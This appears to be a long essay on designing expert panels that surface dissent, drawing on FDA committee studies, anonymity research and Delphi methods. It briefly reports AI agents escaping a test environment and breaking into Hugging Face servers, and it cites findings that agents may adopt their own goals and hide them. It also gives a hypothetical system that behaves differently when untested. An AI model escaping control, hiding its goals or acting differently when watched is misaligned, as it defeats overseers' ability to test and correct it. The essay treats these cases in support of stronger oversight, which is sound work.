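The small difference among experts could easily be due to chance. Excluding every vote by a member with ties would have changed only five outcomes, in no consistent direction. The gaps were larger among consumer and patient representatives, so ties may matter more for people with less expertise, but these groups accounted for only 6% of the conflicts and their gaps might also be due to chance. An earlier study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that members with ties voted for approval more often. The institute's board included lawyers from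 Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation, although the votes themselves are public.

Cooper and Golec (2019), two members of the institute's team, extended the analysis in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak association between conflicts and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Nearly nine in ten conflicts between 2002 and 2012 involved a competitor of the company whose drug was under review, and a member paid by a competitor might prefer to see the drug fail. But in the earlier data, members with ties to a competitor voted for approval as often as members with ties to the drug's own maker (65%), so this preference is at best part of the explanation for the reversal.

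These studies fit the view that a tie does not reliably push an expert's vote in one direction, but they cannot show that ties are harmless. The FDA had already screened out some conflicts before anyone voted, so those that remained were probably milder. Votes also do not record what members left unsaid. An expert could vote against a drug and still withhold the observation that would have persuaded her colleagues, perhaps because it came from work for a company that might hire her again.

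### Why the best-informed experts have ties

Drug companies and regulators both look for the people who understand a disease best. The companies pay these experts to run trials or sit on review boards, where they learn things about the drug that nobody else knows. The Searle Civil Justice Institute cites a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said that industry had contributed to their most important work. In the same survey, researchers with industry relationships had published more of the leading papers.

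It is hard to tell whether a member with financial ties votes differently because of the money or because of what she knows. Most of the debate relies on comparing average approval rates, which cannot separate the two. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), by Camara and Kyle, proposes a statistical model of FDA voting that estimates each member's skill and bias separately, using degrees, fields, scientific output and payments from companies.

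Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of members on the FDA's committees fell sharply after Congress effectively barred those with conflicts of interest in 2007. Votes for approval rose, the opposite of what the reformers wanted. This may be because less expert members miss more faults. Other things may have changed over the same years, including the drugs, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

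The overlap is at least as great in AI, where few people can study the most advanced systems closely unless a developer employs them or gives them access. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that industry pays for much AI research and that four of the forty members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI hold their main jobs at big American technology firms. A cardiologist who offends one drug company can work with twenty others, while a specialist in frontier AI systems has a handful of possible employers and a few foundations to turn to.

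### Speaking up at work

People also weigh the risk of speaking up in ordinary workplaces. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors. In an earlier study of hospital units, she was surprised to find that the better-led units recorded more medication errors, and she concluded that their nurses were more willing to report them. Similarly, a sponsor might mistake the panel with the most objections for the worst-run one.

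James Detert and Edmondson later studied why people keep quiet even under bosses who have never punished anyone. In 2011 they described beliefs that employees take for granted: that criticising a practice insults the boss who set it up, that nobody should speak without solid data or a solution, that it is wrong to bypass a boss or embarrass one in public, and that speaking up harms a career. These beliefs helped to predict silence even after accounting for people's present circumstances. Some apply only loosely to panels, because the chair is not the members' boss, but the belief about solid data applies fully. An engineer who once saw a system misbehave, and cannot yet reproduce the fault, has the kind of evidence that people think they must not mention.

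A formal right to dissent does not remove the fear of career harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion" that a separate panel must examine, and it forbids reprisals. In an internal study in 2018, some staff who had used the agency's formal channels said that their careers had suffered for it. These accounts cannot prove that dissent caused the setbacks, since people who lose an argument may blame it for later disappointments, but they can still discourage colleagues from speaking up.

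### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

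OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the same explanation from the company. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting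 safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell how serious the breach was, or whether the company would have punished the same breach in another department.

The case is weak evidence about how panels behave, because the three were employees who had accepted their employer's rules, and OpenAI cannot dismiss an independent panel member. But panels depend on people like them for evidence. The three feared that OpenAI's handling of their departure had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and that effect depends on what the colleagues believe, whichever account is right. Employees invited to testify to a panel will remember that one of the three was told he was dismissed because of his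 contacts with an outside evaluator. Some will conclude that they should follow the rules more carefully, and others that they should say less.

A panel would also need to take seriously the company's point that it cannot let outside investigators in unless it trusts its staff to handle secrets properly. Agreeing in writing, in advance, what a developer's staff may tell the panel could reduce the risk to witnesses.

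### The UN panel and its funders

The United Nations General Assembly appointed the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. According to the UN's *FAQ*, they serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 25 September 2026, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel published no declarations of its members' interests. It had disclosed its funders, the governments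 of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". Dignum had served on the body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published their article has taken money from Omidyar. The authors and the site disclosed both facts, which suggest that few people in this field have no ties.

Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, however, treats the panel as an example of conflicts of interest handled well, because officials assessed the candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on recusal (withdrawing from a matter) where necessary. Secret declarations can protect against bias as effectively as published ones if someone competent reads them, but they give less assurance to readers, who have to trust that this happened.

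The panel's published work shows no sign of leniency towards OpenAI. Four days before Ahmed's article, it issued a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief as finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that members go easy on companies whose backers support their work, but it is not conclusive, because nobody knows what a panel without those ties would have written or whether some member wanted to go further.

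The direction of the pressure is also unclear. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a second group that OpenAI brought in after the break-in. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that the same foundation has ties to Anthropic and backs a centre that supports journalism on AI. Someone who depends on such grants might fear offending the companies whose success will pay for the next round, but might equally fear telling a funder worried about AI that a system looks safe.

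Governments can exert pressure too. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee had close links with Russian state institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

### The fear of seeming complacent

Panel members can face pressure to reject a system, though most discussion of conflicts of interest assumes that the pressure is to approve. On a panel of people alarmed about AI, a member who finds a system acceptable may worry that her colleagues will think she is naive or has been bought. If she keeps her assessment to herself, that is silenced dissent too, and the sponsor will give too much weight to the panel's unanimous "not safe".

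Panel members also face pressure because some mistakes are more visible than others. If a panel clears a dangerous system, an accident may expose the error and everyone will know who voted for it, but if it blocks a safe one, nobody sees what would have happened. A member who wants to avoid being caught out can therefore be expected to lean towards caution, even if no funder influences her. A sponsor may want that caution where the harm would be catastrophic, but it should then come from an agreed standard of proof and not from members protecting themselves.

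In September 2026, former staff of leading AI companies were saying in public that AI might wipe out humanity. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports how members of the UN panel responded. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The panel's two chairs, who do not work for AI companies, said something similar. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, wanted to get away from a debate in which AI either kills everyone or hardly matters. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks, wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. Barral's remark is therefore weak evidence that her employer shaped her opinion.

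Tucker and colleagues saw the opposite problem in the panel's first report. They noted that it emphasized catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and gave less attention to existing harms. They did not question anyone's integrity. Members may think their own subject is the most important one, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal that.

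### Protections and what they cost

Fixed terms stop a sponsor from replacing a member whose findings it dislikes. Members of the UN panel serve for three years, according to the Inquirer. A term protects members less if they hope to renew it, so a single, longer term would be better, although the panel would lose people just as they had learned the work. Fixed terms of any length do not protect members' later grant applications.

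A panel that relies on disclosure loses little expertise, because nobody has to leave. Tucker and colleagues compare three systems: the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review them in confidence. But disclosure only makes the incentive known and does not remove it. Kahl adds that each institution tends to check only the role it is filling. Bengio sat on the advisory board of a British research programme that granted up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The government says the board has no part in choosing grants, but it did not answer a parliamentary question about which interests members had declared.

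Of the protections against this pressure, excluding members with ties to the developer loses the most expertise. The unanimous "safe" of the candid panel of ten had a likelihood ratio of 58. Suppose three of its members have such ties, and a government replaces them with outsiders who notice a fault half as often and raise false alarms at the same rate. The ratio falls to 24. If the three had stayed and voiced only half their doubts, it would have been 29. With these figures, exclusion gives a higher ratio only if members with ties would voice fewer than about 36% of their doubts. The calculation may overstate the case for keeping them, because it assumes they notice faults as readily as anyone else, and their ties could make them more inclined to believe the developer.

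Panels can often avoid the choice by separating evidence from judgement. Experts with ties, such as the developer's staff, can answer questions and leave before the others deliberate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a similar division, with a core committee free of direct ties to industry or government and at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. Because a few companies employ so many of the specialists, the core committee would need members with enough technical knowledge to tell when a witness is leaving something out.

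Whistleblower laws help a developer's staff more than they help panel members. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, protects employees who assess the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Panel members are rarely employees of the company they are judging. They risk losing invitations or collaborations, and a court cannot order a foundation to favor their proposals. Peer anonymity, which would keep panel members from knowing which colleague raised a doubt, may protect them better.

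Members from outside the field have less to lose. Visser and Swank argue that the deciding vote should go to whoever cares least about appearing competent, and that requiring unanimous approval achieves this if members cannot misrepresent the evidence. On an AI panel, a retired aviation safety engineer or a statistician from another discipline would fit this description. Such an outsider would notice fewer technical faults and might have leanings of their own. On the FDA's committees, consumer representatives were less likely than experts to vote for approval, and patient representatives were more likely. Outsiders are probably most useful for asking questions that specialists avoid for fear of looking ignorant, provided that someone else on the panel knows enough to judge the answers.

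## Written positions before discussion, and anonymity

Some panels ask each member to write down what they think before the first meeting, then circulate the answers without names. This deals with several causes of silence. Members write before any eminent colleague has spoken, and nobody can hold an unsigned doubt against them when they next apply for a grant. The practice combines four choices that a panel can make separately, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

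### Four choices

A panel can ask each member for an initial written position before she hears any other member's view, so that it records a judgement her colleagues have not yet influenced. This takes some care in a small field, where two members may have discussed the question at a conference the week before.

The panel also chooses whether to put names on the positions, and whether to ask for a verdict ("not safe"), the reasons for it ("it once switched off a log"), or both. The secretary can circulate the answers before the meeting, reveal them near the end, or seal them as a record.

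A promise of anonymity means little until the panel says from whom it will hide the author.

| The panel hides the author from | What this guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Other members (peer anonymity) | Deference to senior colleagues, and resentment that outlasts the panel | Members cannot question the author directly or allow for her expertise |
| The chair | A chair who favours one answer or recommends people for the next panel | The chair cannot check an objection for conflicts of interest |
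| The sponsor | Losing a contract or a second term | The sponsor cannot see whether one faction wrote all the objections |
| The public | Harassment, and trouble with an employer | Readers cannot hold a member to her record |

A panel can combine these freely, except that hiding an author's identity from her peers also requires hiding it from the public until the discussion ends, since her peers can read whatever the public reads.

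### Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

Three established procedures start with private writing. One is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and the experts never have to meet. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, often with some of the reasons, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the median or average of the final answers. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000. By the last round the highest was only about twice the lowest, though nobody could check whether the estimates had converged on the right number.

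In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the tests of Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who answered once and alone in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, and they warned that most of the tests used students and a simplified version of the method.

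In the nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven devised, members sit in one room and write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time while someone lists them on a chart. The group discusses each idea only to clarify it, and members rank the ideas privately. In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq compared 60 groups of seven on one task, describing the job of a student dormitory counsellor. Nominal groups produced about 33 ideas on average, Delphi groups 29, and groups that simply talked 18. These counts don't measure how good the ideas were. Nominal groups did at least as well as the anonymous Delphi groups even though their members read out their own ideas, so most of the gain seems to come from writing first.

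The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant of Delphi that lets experts talk to each other. Each expert privately gives a best estimate, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then sees everyone's estimates without names and discusses why they differ. Each expert estimates again alone, and a facilitator averages the results. In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a test in which 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled forecasts almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. All eight groups used the protocol, so the study does not show how it compares with an ordinary meeting.

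A good result for any of these procedures supports the procedure as a whole, but it does not show whether the private writing, the anonymity or the second round was responsible.

### The argument in four premises

The case for unsigned written positions depends on four premises:

1. Members arrive with different views or evidence.
2. They state them more freely when nobody has spoken yet and they need not sign.
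3. The panel weighs an unsigned objection as seriously as a signed one.
4. The gain outweighs the loss of the chance to question the author and hold her to account.

Written positions can contain only what members know, so collecting them adds nothing if everyone has read the same file and noticed nothing. A panel can reduce this risk by giving each member a different part of the evidence to examine closely before anyone writes.

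Discussion does not reliably improve on the judgements experts make separately. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments with panels that judged grant proposals. Different panels agreed with each other less after their discussions than individual reviewers had agreed beforehand. In a similar study of hospital care, discussion brought the two reviewers in each pair closer together but did not bring different pairs closer to each other. Some of a panel's agreement is therefore specific to that panel, and a sponsor who receives only the final verdict does not see the more consistent individual judgements made before discussion.

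### Writing first

A written form collects a view from everyone, including people who would stay silent in a discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) report in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* that reviewers at NeurIPS 2016, a leading machine learning conference, took part in the online discussion of a paper only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, the conference had only their written reviews.

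Stelmakh and colleagues ran their own trial at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020 to test whether the person who opens a discussion sways the rest. Every ICML reviewer writes a review and gives a score from 1 to 6 before the discussion opens. The team chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For about half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to speak first, and for the others the least favourable. Later they asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in. The requests created a large difference between the groups, with the reviewers who opened the discussions having given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

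The conference accepted 21% of papers when a reviewer who favoured the paper opened the discussion, and 25% when the opener was unfavourable, a gap that could be due to chance. If reviewers had followed the opener, papers with a favourable opener should have done better. Openers moved towards their colleagues' scores. Discussion narrowed the spread of scores by about a fifth without changing their average.

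This is encouraging, but it does not show that writing first protected the reviewers, because no group talked without having written. An older experiment also counts against that explanation. Timothy McGuire and colleagues found in 1987 that the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than the opinions its members had given in a survey beforehand. Like the reviewers, those members had committed themselves before talking. But the first speakers in that experiment had chosen to speak, so they may have been the most forceful members. Unlike McGuire's participants, the ICML reviewers could also read each other's reviews, with the reasons, before anyone opened the discussion.

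Conference reviewing also differs from a safety panel in who tends to stay quiet. At ICML, reviewers who gave low scores were more active in discussion. A reviewer risks little by rejecting a paper, but a panel member may face repercussions for objecting to a system that the sponsor hopes to release.

### Leaving out the name

Asch's students made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers down, but the group never saw those answers. On an expert panel, colleagues do read an unsigned position, so its author still has to consider how they will react and whether they will guess who wrote it.

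*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) pooled 12 experiments in which 1,432 people in 332 groups made decisions or collected ideas through linked computers. Some groups saw the author's name on each comment and others did not. Anonymity correlated strongly with critical remarks (0.51 across six experiments) and weakly with the total number of comments (0.17), but had almost no correlation with the quality of decisions (−0.02 across eight experiments).

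Even the extra criticism depended on where people sat. In one of the experiments, anonymous people were more critical than named people when they shared a room, but less critical when they sat apart. Earlier reviews had found that such computer systems do improve decisions. Postmes and Lea think the benefit probably comes from the order the software imposes, or from letting everyone type at once.

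Most of these experiments put together groups for 30 or 40 minutes with nothing at stake. Anonymity does little for people who have nothing to fear, so the near-zero result is weak evidence of how it would affect a panel member whose next grant depends on a colleague in the room.

The trial by Rastogi and colleagues came closer to that situation, because it involved real experts judging work in their field. At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they randomly divided 632 papers and 578 reviewers between named and anonymous discussions. Reviewers wrote 0.53 messages per paper when anonymous and 0.46 when named, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Surprisingly, the increase came from professors and other senior researchers, who wrote 0.49 messages per paper when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Students and postdoctoral researchers, whom anonymity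 should protect most, posted about equally often in both conditions (0.58 and 0.57).

Reviewers in the anonymous discussions did not report feeling more comfortable about disagreeing than those in the discussions with names. Their average answer was slightly lower, but fewer than a quarter of reviewers replied to the survey and the gap could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the meta-reviewers, who oversee the discussion of each paper, saw every name in both conditions, and a junior reviewer may worry more about them than about the other reviewers. A language model's politeness ratings of the messages showed no difference between the conditions, although some organisers had feared that people would be ruder without names.

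Anonymity can also make people conform more. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2001), Postmes, Spears and colleagues subtly primed groups to value either efficiency or concern for others, and anonymous groups then solved their tasks in line with the primed value. Their theory is that people who cannot see each other as individuals pay more attention to what the group has in common, provided they feel they belong to it. Panel members who think of themselves as "the AI safety community", or as the sensible people who are not alarmists, might therefore follow their group's line more closely when they are anonymous.

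### Whether an unsigned objection counts

Anonymity may encourage dissent but make it less persuasive. In *The Eyes Have It*, McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997) gave groups an investment decision in the form of a hidden profile. Some groups met face to face, and others typed, with or without names. People with a minority view argued for it most often when they were anonymous, but their arguments had the most influence on private opinions and group decisions when they met face to face. Members of the anonymous groups also couldn't see or hear each other, so the missing names may explain only part of the loss of influence.

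*Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) offers as a reason that anonymous people lose some of their means of persuading others. In that laboratory study, anonymous groups made up for this by writing more persuasive messages and finding ways to label one another. They were no less likely than named groups to reach consensus.

A panel can roughly estimate whether anonymity would help by comparing the share of doubts that would be both voiced and taken seriously with and without names. Suppose members voice half of their doubts when they have to sign them, and the panel takes 80% of signed objections seriously. Then 40% of all doubts get a proper hearing. If members would voice 80% of their doubts anonymously, anonymity helps only if the panel takes more than half of the unsigned objections seriously. If members are braver and voice 90% of their doubts under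 their own names, 72% get a proper hearing. Even if members voiced every doubt anonymously, anonymity would then help only if the panel took more than 72% of unsigned objections seriously. Anonymity can therefore help when members are afraid to sign their objections, but it may weaken panels whose members are already willing to do so.

Names also influence whom a panel believes. Rastogi and colleagues studied papers with both senior and junior reviewers. With names visible, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score in 50% of cases and to a junior reviewer's in 25%, and the rest were ties. Without names, the figures were 40% and 30%. Senior reviewers wrote slightly more of the reviews in the named condition, which may explain a little of the difference.

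Rastogi and colleagues call this influence undue. They may be right, but the trial did not measure which papers deserved acceptance, and the senior reviewers may have been better judges. On an AI panel, a reader has good reason to trust a cryptographer more about stolen passwords than about training methods. The secretary can keep some of this information by adding a short description of the author's experience, such as "has tested this system", but each description makes the author easier to identify.

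### Questions the author cannot answer

A colleague who doubts a signed objection can ask its author how many times she saw the fault and whether anything else could explain it. If the objection is anonymous, a secretary who knows the author can pass questions and answers between them. This is slower than talking directly, but it keeps most of the benefit.

Accountability is harder to replace, because a member with ties to a competitor could submit a groundless objection without anyone knowing whose it was. Named discussion can also be abused. Of the 167 people who answered this question in the survey, 12 said they had encountered dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names. Some described authors who learned their reviewers' identities and pressured them for a good review. One respondent warned that anonymity makes the discussion itself easier to manipulate. Others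 noted that well-known researchers sometimes reveal who they are in an anonymous discussion to win the argument.

Some reviewers suggested revealing the names once the discussion was over. For a conference, that would let reviewers again receive credit or blame for what they wrote, with little harm. But if members of a safety panel knew their names would come out, they would probably write as cautiously as if they had signed. It seems better for the secretary to keep the names and for the panel to agree beforehand on the one circumstance in which the chair may ask for a name, such as evidence that someone invented an observation.

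This drawback is much smaller when the author gives her reasons and not only her conclusion. If she reports that the system behaves differently when a certain cue is absent, her colleagues can test the claim without knowing who made it. If she writes only "I do not think it is safe", they have nothing specific to test and cannot ask her why.

### Verdicts that circulate too early

Sharing verdicts too early can also harm a panel's decision. In the simplest version of the proposal, everyone submits a verdict and the panel opens by reading them out. Four hidden-profile experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), reported in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, are evidence against doing this. In the first three, each participant read part of the information about some candidates, and the experimenters told some participants which candidates the other members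 supposedly preferred. All participants then received the information that the other members held. According to strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later*, the participants acted as an airline's hiring committee choosing a pilot.

People who knew the other members' preferences paid less attention to new information and were less likely to find the best candidate. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations, that participants were defending their own position or that they simply had more to read. Participants still did worse when they were told that one of the other members favoured the right candidate, so one member's correct preference is little help if the others stop attending to the reasons for it.

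*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a fourth experiment, which used real discussions. The 180 students, in 60 groups of three, had to pool their facts to find the best of three job candidates. Groups that began by exchanging preferences did far worse. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

A follow-up shows that learning others' preferences can impair the judgment of people who think most of the group agrees with them. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, asked students to choose between two applicants for a job at a travel agency. Each student read one sheet of facts, privately picked an applicant, and then received three more sheets, supposedly from the other members. These always made the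 other applicant the better choice. After reading them, 53% of the students who knew nothing about the others' preferences switched to the better applicant, compared with only 22% of those who believed that two of the three others agreed with them. Students who believed that all three disagreed with them switched about as often as the uninformed (56%), though some of them may just have joined the majority.

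Part of the reason was that people who thought others shared their preference gave more credit to new facts that supported it. In some sessions the experimenters also told students that one applicant was demonstrably better. This made students judge new facts more evenly, but only if they did not know what the others preferred.

Suppose these rates held on a panel of twelve, where eight members lean towards "safe" and the combined evidence shows that they are wrong. If the eight read that evidence without knowing how the panel divides, about four of them change their minds. If the secretary has already announced the eight-to-four split, only about two do. Provided the other four members hold firm, the panel ends at eight to four for "not safe" in the first case and six to six in the second. Experts may be more careful than students, or more stubborn, so the example is a guide only to the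 direction of the effect, not its size.

Removing the names would not help here, because the students were reacting to the number of people who agreed with them. People can also be swayed after they have written a full assessment. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues in which scientific reviewers saw invented scores from other reviewers and changed their own 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of high scores and raised only 24% of low ones, so early verdicts can also push a group towards rejection.

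Delphi groups do well even though the coordinator circulates everyone's estimates after the first round, probably because of the tasks used to test them. Many tests used general-knowledge questions or forecasts, where each person's estimate carries a little independent information and better-informed members tend to stick to theirs. In a hidden profile, the early verdicts all come from the same misleading facts, so circulating them only repeats the same mistake.

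The form of the vote may also matter. *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions*, from Academy of Management Insights, summarises research by Michael Johnson and colleagues in which 93 student groups tried to identify the most dangerous of three terrorists and took an unofficial vote before talking. Groups whose members could each spread ten votes across the suspects were right 45% of the time, compared with 31% for groups with one vote per person and 32% for groups that ranked the suspects. That lead is about four groups out of 31, which could be luck, and the study had no comparison group without a poll. But the result fits the idea that people change their minds more easily when they have expressed their doubt as a proportion.

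The evidence therefore favours collecting and circulating grounds first, asking for verdicts only after members have read them, and revealing the verdicts only after the panel has discussed the grounds. Even a private verdict at the start is risky, since most of Faulmüller's students, who chose early and told nobody, kept a wrong choice after seeing the full evidence.

With this order, the panel gives up the simplest record of what members thought alone. Their written doubts replace part of that record, and a sealed verdict, given after reading the grounds but before meeting, replaces the rest. The sealed verdict is in one way more useful than the record it replaces. Members have already considered the written evidence when they give it, so any change between the sealed verdict and the final vote must have come from the meeting, where they faced both arguments and pressure. An outside reader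 who sees that six members changed their minds in one afternoon can ask which new argument moved them.

### A panel of twelve

Suppose a government gives twelve specialists four weeks to say whether a developer may release a new AI system. They could work as follows.

| Time | Members | Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | Read the developer's file and make their own checks, without discussing the system with each other | Gives each member a different part of the evidence to examine closely |
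| End of week 2 | Hand in the first form, which asks for grounds | Sorts the answers by topic and merges duplicates |
| Week 3 | Read the combined list and send in questions | Circulates the list without names and passes on questions and replies |
| End of week 3 | Hand in the second form, which asks how likely it is that the system meets the agreed standard | Seals the answers |
| Week 4 | Discuss the list topic by topic, look at the sealed answers, then all vote at once | Reveals the spread of the sealed answers without names |

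The first form does not ask whether the system is safe. It asks:

1. What have you seen, measured or heard about this system that may not be in the file?
2. Which claim in the file convinces you least, and what test would settle it?
3. What is the best evidence that the system is safe?
4. Do you hold relevant information that you are not free to disclose?
5. Have you discussed the system with another member?

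Because everyone has to answer the second and third questions, a critical answer doesn't single anyone out, and colleagues cannot easily infer a verdict from the balance of the list. Some members will pad their answers with trivial complaints, which the secretary can put at the end of each topic.

Sorting by topic matters as much as removing names. If the secretary circulated twelve whole forms, anyone who recognised one sentence would know who wrote the rest of that form. Merging duplicates also corrects the advantage that common facts have in conversation, because a benchmark that all twelve members mention takes up one line on the list, the same as something only one of them has seen. The secretary should still record how many members reported each item independently, because two separate sightings of a strange fault are much stronger evidence than one.

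The engineer who watched an earlier version of the system in her laboratory might find her answer listed as "An earlier version behaved differently when no test was running (one report, not yet repeated)". The statistician asks how many runs she saw. Two days later he reads that there were six and that the system behaved differently in four of them. He has the answer to a question he would have asked in the meeting, before any eminent colleague has called the test results impressive.

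Panel members may still work out who wrote an anonymous comment. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, asked 124 business students in groups of three to five to discuss workplace privacy through a system that removed names, and then to guess who had written each comment. They guessed correctly 60% of the time, compared with 35% expected by chance. They were most accurate on jokes (68%), and students who had been in closer contact with their group guessed better. Longer or more vivid comments were no easier to attribute.

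Anonymous comments are harder to attribute in larger groups. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven workplace groups of 13 to 26 people who had known each other for about five years. Members' guesses about who wrote a comment were right 12% of the time, against 6% by chance, and the rate ranged from 1% to 29% across groups. On a panel of twelve, a member guessing among eleven colleagues would be right 9% of the time by chance. If members again did about twice as well as chance, roughly one guess in six would be right. In the rest, they would blame the wrong person, who might face consequences for an objection she never made.

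These averages cover all kinds of comments, and a serious objection on a specialist panel is easier to trace than most. Suppose only three of the twelve members had access to the earlier version. The topic alone raises the statistician's chance of guessing the author from one in eleven to one in three. If the report also contains a phrase that the engineer uses eight times as often as the other two, he can be 80% sure that she wrote it. The guessers in these experiments relied on memory, but a panel member today can give a language model the unsigned text and his colleagues' published papers and ask for the closest match.

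The secretary can disguise an author's writing style by restating each item in plain words, and the author can check the result before it circulates. A language model could do the rewriting, as long as it is not the developer's. Identifying details are harder to remove, because the details that would reveal the engineer's identity also make her report useful. Reducing her report to "A member has concerns about the tests" would fully protect her identity but give the panel almost no information.

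If an observation is repeatable, having a second member rerun the test makes it more credible and protects its author. The secretary asks the developer for access to the earlier version on the panel's behalf, and a member who has never used it runs the test during week 3. If the fault appears, the list can report it as the panel's own result, and the engineer can discuss it in the meeting like everyone else.

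## Voting in turn or all at once: the FDA's advisory committees

The panel of twelve ends its work with a simultaneous vote. The best evidence on whether voting simultaneously matters comes from the FDA, whose advisory committees voted in turn until the summer of 2007 and have voted all at once since. The FDA publishes full meeting transcripts, so researchers can compare hundreds of real safety judgements made under the two rules.

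### How a committee votes

The FDA calls a committee together for its harder cases, such as a drug whose trials gave conflicting results. A standing committee usually has eleven members, and the agency adds specialists for particular meetings. Everyone receives background papers from the FDA and the drug company. Most meetings last a day. The company and the FDA's staff present their analyses, members question them, and registered members of the public may speak. The committee then discusses questions the FDA wrote beforehand, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and votes on each.

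Under the old rule, the chair asked one member to begin. That member gave their name, their vote and perhaps a reason, then the next person at the table did the same. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the first member called on at the 1999 meeting on Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Members now vote simultaneously. They first did so by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons. Once the tally is known, each member states their name and vote for the record and can explain the vote. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that when members vote in turn, early votes might sway later voters, perhaps without their noticing, and a remark midway through might change the meaning of the question.

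### Fewer unanimous votes

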